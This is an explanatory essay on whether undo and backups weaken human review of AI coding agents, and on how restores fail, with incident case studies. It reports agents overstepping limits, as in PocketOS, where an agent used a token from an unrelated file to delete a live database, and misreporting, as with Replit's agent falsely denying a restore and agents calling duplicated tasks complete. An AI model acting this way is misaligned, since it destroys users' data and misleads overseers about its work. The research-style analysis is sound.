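Since the volume of pull requests tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Yet the total amount of careful review did not fall. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without a comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have a fixed amount of time for careful reading than to have stopped caring.

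Reviewers did not treat AI-written work more lightly either. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors produced it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in the open-source projects it examined closed without any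 explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although developers merged them faster.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Developers undo a merged change by merging a revert, a second change that reverses the first. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues would have expected reverts to rise if lighter review had let many more serious faults through. The decline is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and against developers having merged almost anything and relied on reverts to undo the bad changes.

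But the revert rate also depends on how often people notice faults, and how often they then reverse the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and developers notice five of these and revert two. With lighter review, 20 in 100 might be faulty. If people who never read the code notice only a quarter of these faults, they still find five and revert two. The revert rate is the same, but the number of unnoticed faults has tripled from 5 to 15.

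Security holes are a likely example, since they can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner over code from the programmers they studied and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote entirely themselves.

Developers may also repair faults without reverting anything. At the company that He and colleagues studied, they estimate that bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones from AI-written code. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in the same project within two weeks than to add a feature there. This comparison doesn't count fixes by other people or faults that emerge later.

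Even if the fault rate per change really is constant, people introduce more faults when they merge more changes. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40 per cent. A revert also can't bring back customer data that the faulty code deleted.

The revert rate is also weak evidence of how careful people were, because it measures results. Automated reviewers may have caught what human reviewers missed, in which case people could safely check less. The company's developers could revert merged code throughout the study, including in 2024, when people still reviewed nearly nine in ten pull requests. So the ability to revert cannot by itself explain why human review later declined, though it may have made the decline easier to accept.

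### Why people might check less

A search found no study that varied whether people could roll back an agent's work and then measured how carefully they reviewed it. The claim that people check an agent less when they can undo its work is therefore an inference from the Yahoo! Pipes and map experiments and Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, with weaker support from research into antivirus software.

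In the closest study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks. After the agent sent an email to a professor, which they could not unsend, the students rated their wish for it to ask first at 4.65 out of 5 on average. Their trust in the agent was lowest for this task, at 3.10.

The email was also the only task in which the agent's work reached somebody else, so its visibility may have mattered as much as its permanence. The students were less worried about another task the researchers classed as irreversible, in which the agent checked whether coursework was ready to submit, than about the email. The study asked what people wanted, not how carefully they checked.

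Even a sudden change when Anthropic launched checkpoints would have been hard to interpret, because the same release included a more capable model and a new interface. Users might have checked less because the new model made fewer mistakes.

Several other explanations fit the data as well as undo does. The reviewers studied by He and colleagues were short of time, and Anthropic's experienced users may have learned to trust the agent. Approving requests is also tedious. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and received one clearly dangerous request partway through. They refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Tedium explains this decline better than undo, because nothing suggests that the dangerous command became easier to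 reverse later in the session. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had little of their own to lose.

That experiment could have tested the effect of undo directly if Anthropic had told half the testers that the system saved a snapshot before every command. With about 525 people in each half, it would probably have detected a fall in refusals from 13.6 to 8 per cent. It could easily have missed a smaller fall, because so few testers refused.

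Researchers could learn more by measuring effort as well as mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve a request and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect.

Suppose developers spend an afternoon reviewing an agent's changes, which contain planted errors, and only half of them know that one command restores everything. If undo makes people careless, that half should read faster and miss more of the errors. If the experimenters withdraw the rollback halfway through, developers who were reading quickly because of it should slow down at once. Those who were reading quickly because they trusted the agent should slow down only after seeing it make a mistake, those who were short of time only after getting a later deadline, and those who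 were bored only after a break.

These causes may also work together. A hurried reviewer has to skip some checks, and she may skip those on work she can roll back. The experimenters would therefore need to test rollback with and without a tight deadline, since rollback might make no difference to people with plenty of time.

### Checking afterwards instead of beforehand

People who approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance may be just as careful, because they may check the result instead. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task. Approving them at ten seconds each would take the user over half an hour, and she would have to judge each command before seeing what it does. Reading the finished change might take her 15 minutes and would show her whether it does what she asked. If it doesn't, she can restore a checkpoint and lose little more than the agent's time.

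Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising every step, their checking moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. They would concentrate human attention just before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, because constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent. Anthropic's data give this some support, since users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented but only 3 per cent of individual requests. However, a user may reject a plan because she would prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

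Classifying actions by reversibility could help decide when an agent should ask a person for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that does this on recordings of agents under attack. In all 29 runs where they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, the guard would have asked for approval before that action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, would have done so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The test did not measure whether people would read the requests.

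Checking afterwards can also fail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people judged an agent's work from a record of its steps. With the usual record, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Someone who checks this way may believe she has been careful and give up the chance to roll back the work.

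A user must also check the agent's work while she can still fix what she finds, before the checkpoint expires or a colleague builds on the faulty work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that even with a detailed record, users can discover errors too late to intervene. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system monitors or records the agent's actions, but only two clearly described how anyone could recover from a wrong action. Developers may have recovery methods that they don't describe publicly, but a user who relies on public descriptions would often not know what she could still reverse when she checked.

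## How a restore fails without warning

Even a user who checks an agent's work promptly depends on the undo to fix a mistake. She may face a silent restore failure, where she learns only when she tries the undo that it has stopped working or never covered what she lost.

### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

Claude Code copies a file only when its editing tool is about to change it, so a rewind usually can't reverse a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system that may rewrite or delete many files at once. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, the exception is when the editing tool had already changed the same file in the main conversation. A rewind then reverses the shell command's changes to that file too. To know what a rewind will restore, a user would have to remember how the agent made each change.

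Claude Code tells users about some failed restores. It reports how many files it skipped because they were links to files stored elsewhere, and it may report that it restored nothing when a user rewinds to an expired checkpoint. Anthropic describes no such message for files that a shell command changed. If the agent made all its changes through shell commands, the rewind menu doesn't offer to restore the code.

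Tabnine's coding agent saves a checkpoint only before it edits a file with its own tools. A user who wants to reverse a shell command has to restore an earlier checkpoint, which reverts every file and discards any good work done since. If users let the agent act without asking for approval, it saves no checkpoints. Someone who turned off approval because she expected to roll back bad edits would lose both protections.

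Cline, another coding agent, saves the project's files after every action, including shell commands. Its makers tell users they can let it move fast instead of carefully reviewing each change, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That may be true of mistakes in the project's files. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and found that those that save a project's files generally leave out running programs, software installed elsewhere on the computer and files outside the project. Hermes, one of these systems, also skips any file larger than 10 MB.

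Replit is a website where people build software with an agent. Its page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* tells users they "never have to worry about losing" their work. The same page explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user ticks a box, and even then it restores only the database used for development. The live database that customers use has a separate restore procedure.

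| Agent | When it saves a checkpoint | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At every user prompt | Most changes by shell commands, and most subagents' edits |
| Tabnine | Before it edits a file, if it asks for approval | No checkpoint before a shell command, and none when it acts without approval |
| Hermes | Before file edits, and before shell commands it recognises as destructive | Files over 10 MB |
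| Cline | After every action | Running programs, and files outside the project |
| Replit | When the agent reaches a milestone | The live database, and the development database unless the user includes it |

A restore can also leave a project in a state that never existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a research system that restores an agent's files but not the Git history stored at the top of the project folder. After a rewind, the history still lists the agent's commits, while the files look as they did before the agent made them. Only 2 of the 82 test tasks had a repository at the top of the project folder, but programmers often start an agent at the top of a repository, so the problem may be more common in real work.

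Restores can also fail because of faults in the program. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a dialog box read "you can always undo this later", but that they then couldn't undo the restore. In August 2026, other users of Cursor's forum started threads about a revert that did not work and an agent that went back to an old snapshot after the computer slept. These complaints don't show how often restores fail, since people whose restores worked had no reason to post.

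### An agent that goes back when the world does not

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can do new damage because the agent may lose its record of an action and repeat it. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and crashes before it saves the result. The system correctly restores the agent to its last checkpoint, which was made before the payment, so the agent pays again.

*ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks for building agents and found that none guarantees that an action on an outside service happens only once. Google warns users of its framework that a rewind can't undo effects outside it. Ordinary programs often avoid double payments by attaching a reference number to each request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same number. After a restore, an agent may write the request again with a new number, and the bank then treats it as a new payment.

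A rollback can also erase the only record of something that still exists. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key, and the run fails before the agent records which key it received. After the restore, the agent asks again and gets a second key. It keeps track of that one, but the first key still works without anyone knowing about it.

A restore can also cause errors when the user restores one part of the agent's state and not another, as Claude Code and Cline both allow. Suppose an agent repairs a faulty file, tests it and notes that it passed. If the user then restores the files from before the repair but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the faulty file as tested. Wu and colleagues found that such failures were common in 1,735 runs of benchmark tasks on five systems.

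An agent can repeat an action even without a restore, if it never learns whether its first attempt worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, such as billing and email, that were made to fail in various ways. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, and the agent could look up the result at once, the strongest models repeated the request in only 0.5 per cent of runs. They repeated it in 56 per cent of runs when the request was still on its way.

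Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this. Suppose a payment request gets no answer. It may never have reached the bank, or it may be delayed and go through in an hour. Until then, the bank's records look the same in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost payment within half an hour has to resend the request, so it will also resend a delayed one, and the customer will pay twice. The agent could wait longer, but unless it knows the longest possible delay, it can't tell when it is safe to resend.

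Li caused these failures deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often agents pay twice in practice. But in 90 per cent of the runs in which an agent had duplicated something, it reported the task as complete. A user who relied on that report would not know there was anything to undo.

### Backups that were not there

A backup job can fail every night without anybody noticing. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear the database directory on a standby server but ran the command on the live one. He stopped it within seconds, but it had already deleted most of the roughly 300 GB of data there.

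According to GitLab's public postmortem, nearly all of the company's recovery methods failed. The storage for the daily backups was empty because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time it ran. The system emailed a notice of each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked a required signature. Nobody had switched on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, and the standby server was already empty.

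GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer happened to make for a test about six hours earlier. It lost the changes made since then, which it estimated at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The engineer had mistaken one server for another, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that the backups had made him careless. The case shows only that a company can go on believing it has backups when it doesn't.

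A backup may also exist but be useless. In June 2026, mycal2 (2026) told the cloud host Railway that a dental website's live database was empty, in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*. Railway's system listed daily backups from April of about 1.1 GB each, but every restore created a new volume, or virtual disk, that never connected to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes.

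On 20 June, Railway's staff said that the April backups were intact. Five days later they said that the backups had never contained the customer's records, which had vanished from the database before Railway made the oldest backup. The faulty restore had hidden this problem. The staff seem to have called the backups intact because the files existed, without checking their contents. Engineers rebuilt the main records from traces of deleted data on the disk, but could not recover some photo galleries and opening hours.

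### PocketOS

The best-known case involving an agent also happened at Railway. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for tests. The agent had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume.

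To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realised that it also allowed deletions. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database, and the backups attached to it. The whole process took nine seconds.

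When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A language model's account of its earlier behaviour is not a reliable record of what caused it. If this account is right, the agent was wrong about what the deletion would affect, not about whether it could be undone. The case is therefore no evidence that agents take more risks when they expect to be able to undo their actions.

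Crane restored his most recent separate copy, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and his customers had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the destruction "irretrievable".

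Railway recovered the data after about two days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up their own. The agent's command had deleted the records of the customer's backups along with the volume, which made those backups look unavailable.

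Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion took effect at once because a program had sent it directly to Railway's servers. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Someone who had recovered a volume that way could reasonably have expected to recover one after any deletion, much as Word users could expect undo to still work after switching to outline view. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to backups.

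Another customer had lost data in the same way 11 days earlier, in a report that doesn't mention an AI agent. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) sent an instruction to delete one of two conflicting volumes and chose the wrong one. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour window applied only to the website, and they pointed out that the documentation for programmers said so. Railway therefore knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its data, and customers could have learned about it from the documentation.

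In the PocketOS case, Crane therefore held two false beliefs in a row. Until Friday afternoon he thought he had recent backups. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him comparing them to airbags that a driver has paid for but that turn out not to exist. From then until the recovery, he and most people who read about the case had reason to think the data was gone. The second mistake was much less harmful, but it still led him and his customers to spend a weekend on repairs that the recovery made partly unnecessary.

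Railway's recovery may also have encouraged a new false belief about what its safeguards covered. Citing Abdelwahab's article, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, later asked the company to recover a business's live data from its disaster backups. A command inside the database had destroyed the data, but the volume was undamaged. According to the pinned reply, the safeguards that helped PocketOS covered the loss of a volume, not commands that customers run in their own databases. The customer, who had not switched on any backups, accepted the explanation but said the article had arguably made Railway's protection seem wider than it was.

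Other customers drew a safer conclusion from the same events. One said in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that after reading Crane's post they had added another form of backup to Railway's own.

### Replit, and an agent that was wrong about undo

In July 2025, by contrast, a Replit agent that had deleted a customer's database wrongly told him that it could not be restored. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had made this up, and that the company had since required it to search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

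An agent that wrongly says a restore is impossible can cause a loss that the original mistake did not, because a user who believes it may rebuild the database by hand or let the checkpoint expire. An agent that wrongly promises a restore is more dangerous, since the user may approve a deletion she would otherwise have refused. In both cases, the user relies on the agent that makes the mistake to tell her whether it can be reversed. Replit's fix makes sense, but the agent's answers can only be as good as the documentation it finds.

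### A television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

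The agent's role is disputed. TV4's programme director blamed human error and a failed backup system, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4, after an investigation, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. But TV4 has kept the details private and has an interest in how the story looks, so neither version is certain.

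TV4 says that the backup failed but doesn't say how. The raw footage survived, so the producers can make the season again, but they can't recover the editors' decisions about which moments to use and in what order. For a project like this, a backup of the source material protects much less than it seems to, because most of the recent work is in the edit.

### How often restores fail

These cases show how restores fail, but not how often. People report the failures that did serious damage, and few people write a postmortem about a restore that worked. Counting attempted and completed restores at randomly chosen companies would settle the question, but most published figures come from firms that sell backup software.

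Veeam, one of the largest backup companies, announced in 2021 that 58 per cent of backups fail, based on a survey of more than 3,000 IT managers. Its chief technology officer explained that the figure included backups that ended with errors or ran past their allotted time, and restores that missed a company's own targets. So a restore that brought back every file might count as a failure if it took five hours instead of four. The managers were also estimating these rates, and Veeam gains if customers distrust the backups they have.

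The 42 per cent figure would matter a great deal if it meant that backups work only that often. With an undo that reverses 99 per cent of mistakes and cuts the loss from each of those to a hundredth, a user can make about 50 times as many mistakes before being worse off than with no undo. With a backup that worked only 42 per cent of the time, the user could make only about 1.7 times as many.

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 per cent reported losing revenue because of agents' failures. The first figure counts only people who had some way to undo an action, so it doesn't show how many others tried to reverse something and couldn't.

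### Why ordinary use does not reveal a broken restore

Someone who uses undo constantly would soon notice if it broke, but a company may restore its nightly backup only once in several years. Each night's run tests the copying but not the restore, and it tests the copying only if somebody would notice an error. GitLab's staff received no emails about failed backups, but they would also have received none if every backup had worked.

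The less often people need a restore, the more likely it is to be broken when they do. Suppose a backup breaks silently b times a year on average, its owner needs a restore n times a year, and she finds and repairs the fault only when a restore fails. If both happen at random, the chance that any given restore fails is

b / (b + n).

If a backup breaks once in five years and someone needs it once in five years, the chance that it is broken when they need it is one half. If they need it every month, the chance is about 1 in 60. A trial restore also helps, because it reveals the fault when nothing has been lost.

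This has an odd consequence for bold users. The number of failed restores a year is

bn / (b + n),

which can never be more than b, however many mistakes the owner makes. In the example, going from one restore in five years to one a month means 60 times as many mistakes, but failed restores only double, from one in ten years to about one in five. Frequent restores soon expose a broken backup, and the owner repairs it. This assumes that she survives the first failure, and PocketOS might not have done so if the three-month-old copy had been all there was.

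No such limit applies to losses outside the recovery boundary. Suppose a developer's agent makes 10 bad changes a month, one of them through a shell command that the checkpoint doesn't cover. If the checkpoint encourages her to let the agent make 40, and the proportions stay the same, she ends up with four a month that she can't undo instead of one. She can repair a broken backup when she discovers it, but this checkpoint is working as designed, so her losses will continue until she learns which changes it leaves out and protects them another way.

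## Backups lost together with the data

A working backup can still burn with the data if both are in the same building. This is a correlated backup loss, in which one event destroys both. The event can also be digital, as at PocketOS, where a single command destroyed the data and its backups.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that a firm's database and its backup each fail in 1 per cent of years. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year 0.01 per cent of the time. But if a tenth of each copy's failures come from events that destroy both, such as a fire in a building they share, those events alone destroy both copies in 0.1 per cent of years, which is 10 times as often.

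Once the database has failed, there is an almost 11 per cent chance that the backup has failed too, so an owner who expects the backup to work 99 times in 100 will find that it works only about 89 times.

Even this understates the difference, because the owner can replace a failed copy before the other one fails. If she always replaces it within a month, independent failures would leave her with nothing about once in 60,000 years. The shared event would still do so once in 1,000 years, because it destroys both copies at once.

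Adding more copies in the same place barely helps, as the table shows. The table uses the same rates as before and doesn't account for replacing failed copies.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| Data and one backup, with no shared causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Data and one backup, with a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Data and two backups, with a tenth of failures shared by all three | 1 in 1,000 |
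| Data and one backup as in the second row, and another backup that shares no causes with them | 1 in 92,500 |

A successful restore, even a trial one, shows that the data was copied and can be restored, but not whether one fire could destroy both the data and its backups.

A user who works more boldly because she trusts her backup deletes more files, but she doesn't make a fire more likely. If that trust adds to her losses from a fire, it is probably because she stops keeping other copies or never asks where the backup is.

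### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

The French company OVHcloud, formerly OVH, was Europe's largest cloud provider when a fire broke out at its Strasbourg site on the night of 9 March 2021. According to Claims Journal's *Blaze Destroys Servers at Europe's Largest Cloud Services Firm* (2021), the company told clients, including the French government, to activate their disaster recovery plans. Clients without a plan could not follow this advice.

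BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents, described a data centre fire in *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). At 00:35, fires started almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of SBG2, one of the site's four buildings in use. One room contained batteries and the other the power equipment connected to them. The fire destroyed all of SBG2 and 4 of the 12 rooms in SBG1. SBG3 stood behind a wall built to resist fire for two hours and suffered much less damage. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable. The investigators could not establish the cause.

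None of the buildings had automatic extinguishers, and the site's protection against power cuts made the fire harder to fight. Its generators were designed to start automatically when the mains failed, so staff had to disable them, and the batteries kept supplying current for about 20 minutes after that. The investigators estimate that the site was not electrically safe until about 2:30, by which time the fire had engulfed SBG2.

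A week later, OVH had a web page listing its services and the state of their backups. TechRadar's *OVH says it doesn't hold backups for some systems affected* reported that some of the data could not be recovered.

### What OVH's customers thought they had bought

One of those customers was France Bati Courtage, which runs a network of franchised brokers for building work. It rented a virtual server from OVH for its websites and paid extra for automatic daily backups. OVH advertised that it exported each backup and replicated it three times. In the contract, it promised storage "physically isolated" from the infrastructure that held the server.

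All the copies were in the same building as the server and burned with it. France Bati Courtage expected to put its sites back online as they had been on 9 March, but OVH did not tell it until 3 April that the backups were gone. France Bati Courtage rebuilt the sites from old copies it had kept itself.

The firm sued, and the Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole ruled on the case in its *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023). OVH argued that it had sold a local backup and that the customer had not bought a remote one. The court found no evidence that OVH had offered a remote backup at the time, or had told the customer that this one was local. The web pages OVH submitted dated from after the fire. The judges added that exporting something means moving it elsewhere, and that a company with 32 data centres could have used another one.

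OVH also relied on two clauses in its standard contract. One excused it from liability for events beyond its control, including fires. The other capped its liability at what the customer had paid over six months, or €1,800.48. The court struck out both. It reasoned that a backup is useful only after a disaster, so a clause excusing OVH in every disaster removed the point of the contract.

Such clauses create moral hazard. If the cap had held, OVH would have borne at most €1,800 of a loss the customer put at about €6.5 million. Apart from protecting its reputation, it would have had little reason to pay for storage in a second building.

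The judges nevertheless awarded only €94,102 in damages and €7,000 in costs, because they found most of the claimed losses unproven. They valued the loss of the websites at a tenth of the figure in the firm's accounts, since the firm could recover most of the content from older copies. They also rejected the claim that OVH had been grossly negligent about fire safety.

The court considered it prudent to hand the backups to a specialist, and OVH had encouraged customers to do so by advertising that they would not have to manage backups themselves. The firm's own copies may well have been old because it believed OVH was keeping the backups safe, but nobody knows how often it would have made copies otherwise. If it did stop for that reason, this would be sensible risk compensation, because a firm that pays someone else to do a job has little reason to do it again unless it suspects the job will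 be done badly.

Another customer, Bluepad, ran its own backup on a second server. It thought that its two servers were in SBG1 and SBG2, but both were in SBG2, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data*. A court awarded it about €150,000. Bluepad had evidently thought about separating the copies but was wrong about where they were. A copy in SBG1 might have been lost too, because the same fire destroyed a third of the rooms there, and OVH later wrote off the building, as Blocks and Files reports.

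OVHcloud said it would appeal both rulings, and a search found no report of the outcome. Customers who had bought no backup had a weaker case. In June 2022, the Lille court declined to hold OVH liable to Adomos, which had rented two servers without the backup option and was therefore responsible for making its own backups.

In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) said it had broken no rule by not installing automatic extinguishers. It was now installing them at every site that lacked them and doubling the standard fire resistance of its rooms from one hour to two. Data Center Dynamics' *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes* reports that OVH also announced free backups and copies kept at other sites. Better fire protection makes it less likely that a fire will destroy both the data and its backups, and a copy at another site protects the data even if such a fire happens.

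### UniSuper and the blank setting

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 647,000 members, lost access to many of its systems in early May 2024. It had kept copies in two places, but Google Cloud's systems deleted both.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains how Google accidentally deleted one of UniSuper's private clouds, a group of servers reserved for a single customer. In early 2023, Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one setting blank. Without their knowledge, the tool set a one-year term, and when the year ended, the system automatically deleted the private cloud.

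Google normally warns customers before carrying out a deletion they requested. UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning. Like Railway's 48-hour window, this safeguard did not cover every way a deletion could start.

In a joint statement with Google Cloud on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) described its protection as duplication in "two geographies". Google later specified that the private cloud ran across two zones, which are separate groups of facilities, within a single region. The difference would matter in a flood or earthquake, since a disaster that reached both zones might spare another region. UniSuper has since added a note to its statement referring readers to Google's account.

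The duplication made no difference here, because both copies belonged to one private cloud and disappeared when the system deleted it. This kind of duplication keeps a service running when equipment fails, so it has to copy every change, including deletions, and can't replace a backup made earlier. A single instruction can delete both copies even if they are on opposite sides of the world.

### Which of UniSuper's backups survived

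The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) claimed that the fund, UniSuper, would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it had not used a third party's backup. An expert quoted in IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) asked how much data UniSuper might have lost without "that extra backup".

Google's account contradicts the stronger claim. The deletion affected only one of UniSuper's several private clouds. It did not touch the backups that UniSuper kept in Google's storage service in the same region. Those backups, along with backup software from another company, were "instrumental" in the restoration.

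In their joint statement, the two companies credited the recovery to backups held with "an additional service provider", while Google later credited its own storage and another company's software. Both accounts may be true, because the fund may have had backups in both places, or the other company's software may have written its copies to Google's storage. Google also has a commercial reason to emphasise that its storage survived. Nobody has published enough detail to show how much UniSuper would have lost if it had relied on either set of backups alone.

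Restoring the service took much longer than deleting it. The outage began on 3 May, according to Capital Brief's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription*. Staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. Members could log in again from 9 May, but iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reports that they would at first see balances from 29 April. All services were back by 15 May, 12 days after the outage began.

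UniSuper thought its duplicates would protect it against both outages and data loss, but they did not protect it against data loss. It also kept separate backups, so trusting the duplicates does not seem to have made it careless. A single case can't show whether it would have backed up more often without the duplicates.

Data and backups can become unavailable together when a provider blocks an account, even if nobody deletes anything. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, PocketOS's host, which took Railway offline. Customers who kept both their data and their only backups at Railway presumably could not reach either until the block ended.

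### The South Korean government data centre

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room in Daejeon, at the main centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that two weeks later the government raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709. The government had begun the recovery without a complete list of the systems to restore.

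The worst loss was the G-Drive, where civil servants stored their work documents. It held 858 terabytes, and The Asia Business Daily reports that about 191,000 people in 74 agencies lost the files they had saved there.

Accounts differ on why the files were lost. A ministry official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* said that the G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was large, slow storage. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (2026) reports that the servers and the backup equipment were in the same space and that copying to a remote site did not work properly. The files and their backup were lost together only if ZDNet Korea is right. The official's statement is more specific about this drive, and BEST Magazine likewise reports that it was the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without a backup.

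Civil servants might reasonably have assumed that someone was backing up a drive run by the government's own data centre, which would have given them little reason to keep copies elsewhere. But it is unclear what they believed, or whether they would have kept more copies if they had known the drive was not backed up.

The other destroyed systems had backups, but many took a long time to restore. By 2 October, engineers had restored 17 per cent of the affected systems. They had restored half after three weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*, and finished after 95 days.

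The delay had to do with what the government had copied. A standby server at another site can take over at once, but if only the data is stored elsewhere, engineers must first find equipment and rebuild the system. According to the Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), standby servers protected only 4.3 per cent of the Daejeon centre. A surviving backup therefore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, especially when one event disables hundreds of systems and their owners all need engineers at the same time.

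### Carelessness at the data centre

The fire involved carelessness by contractors and the data centre, not by the people who lost their files. In September 2026, South Korea's state auditors reported that the work on the batteries had passed through a chain of subcontractors to two unlicensed firms, whose workers had not switched off the power to the battery rack. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the data centre had not checked the firms' licences. Five months before the fire, one of its officials had turned away fire inspectors, saying the server rooms were a security zone.

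These findings contain no evidence that anyone took these risks because they trusted the backups. With so few standby servers, the centre had little protection to rely on. Moral hazard may explain the subcontractors' behaviour, but the auditors' findings don't establish their motives.

Poor backups may even have made the fire harder to control. The centre's staff feared that water would damage the network, so they asked firefighters not to spray it on the equipment. If the staff had known that an up-to-date copy of every system was running in another city, they would have had less reason to protect the machines, and being willing to lose them might have helped.

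Backups that don't share causes of failure with the original data are expensive. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea put the planned cost at about 94 billion won for copying stored data and 250 billion won for running the Daejeon centre in parallel with another in Gongju. The total is nearly as much as the 351.1 billion won of damage that the auditors attribute to the fire. If such a fire would otherwise happen once in 50 years, the new systems would not pay for themselves by limiting fire damage alone, although they would also protect against other disasters. A government could therefore have decided against them without believing its existing backups were enough.

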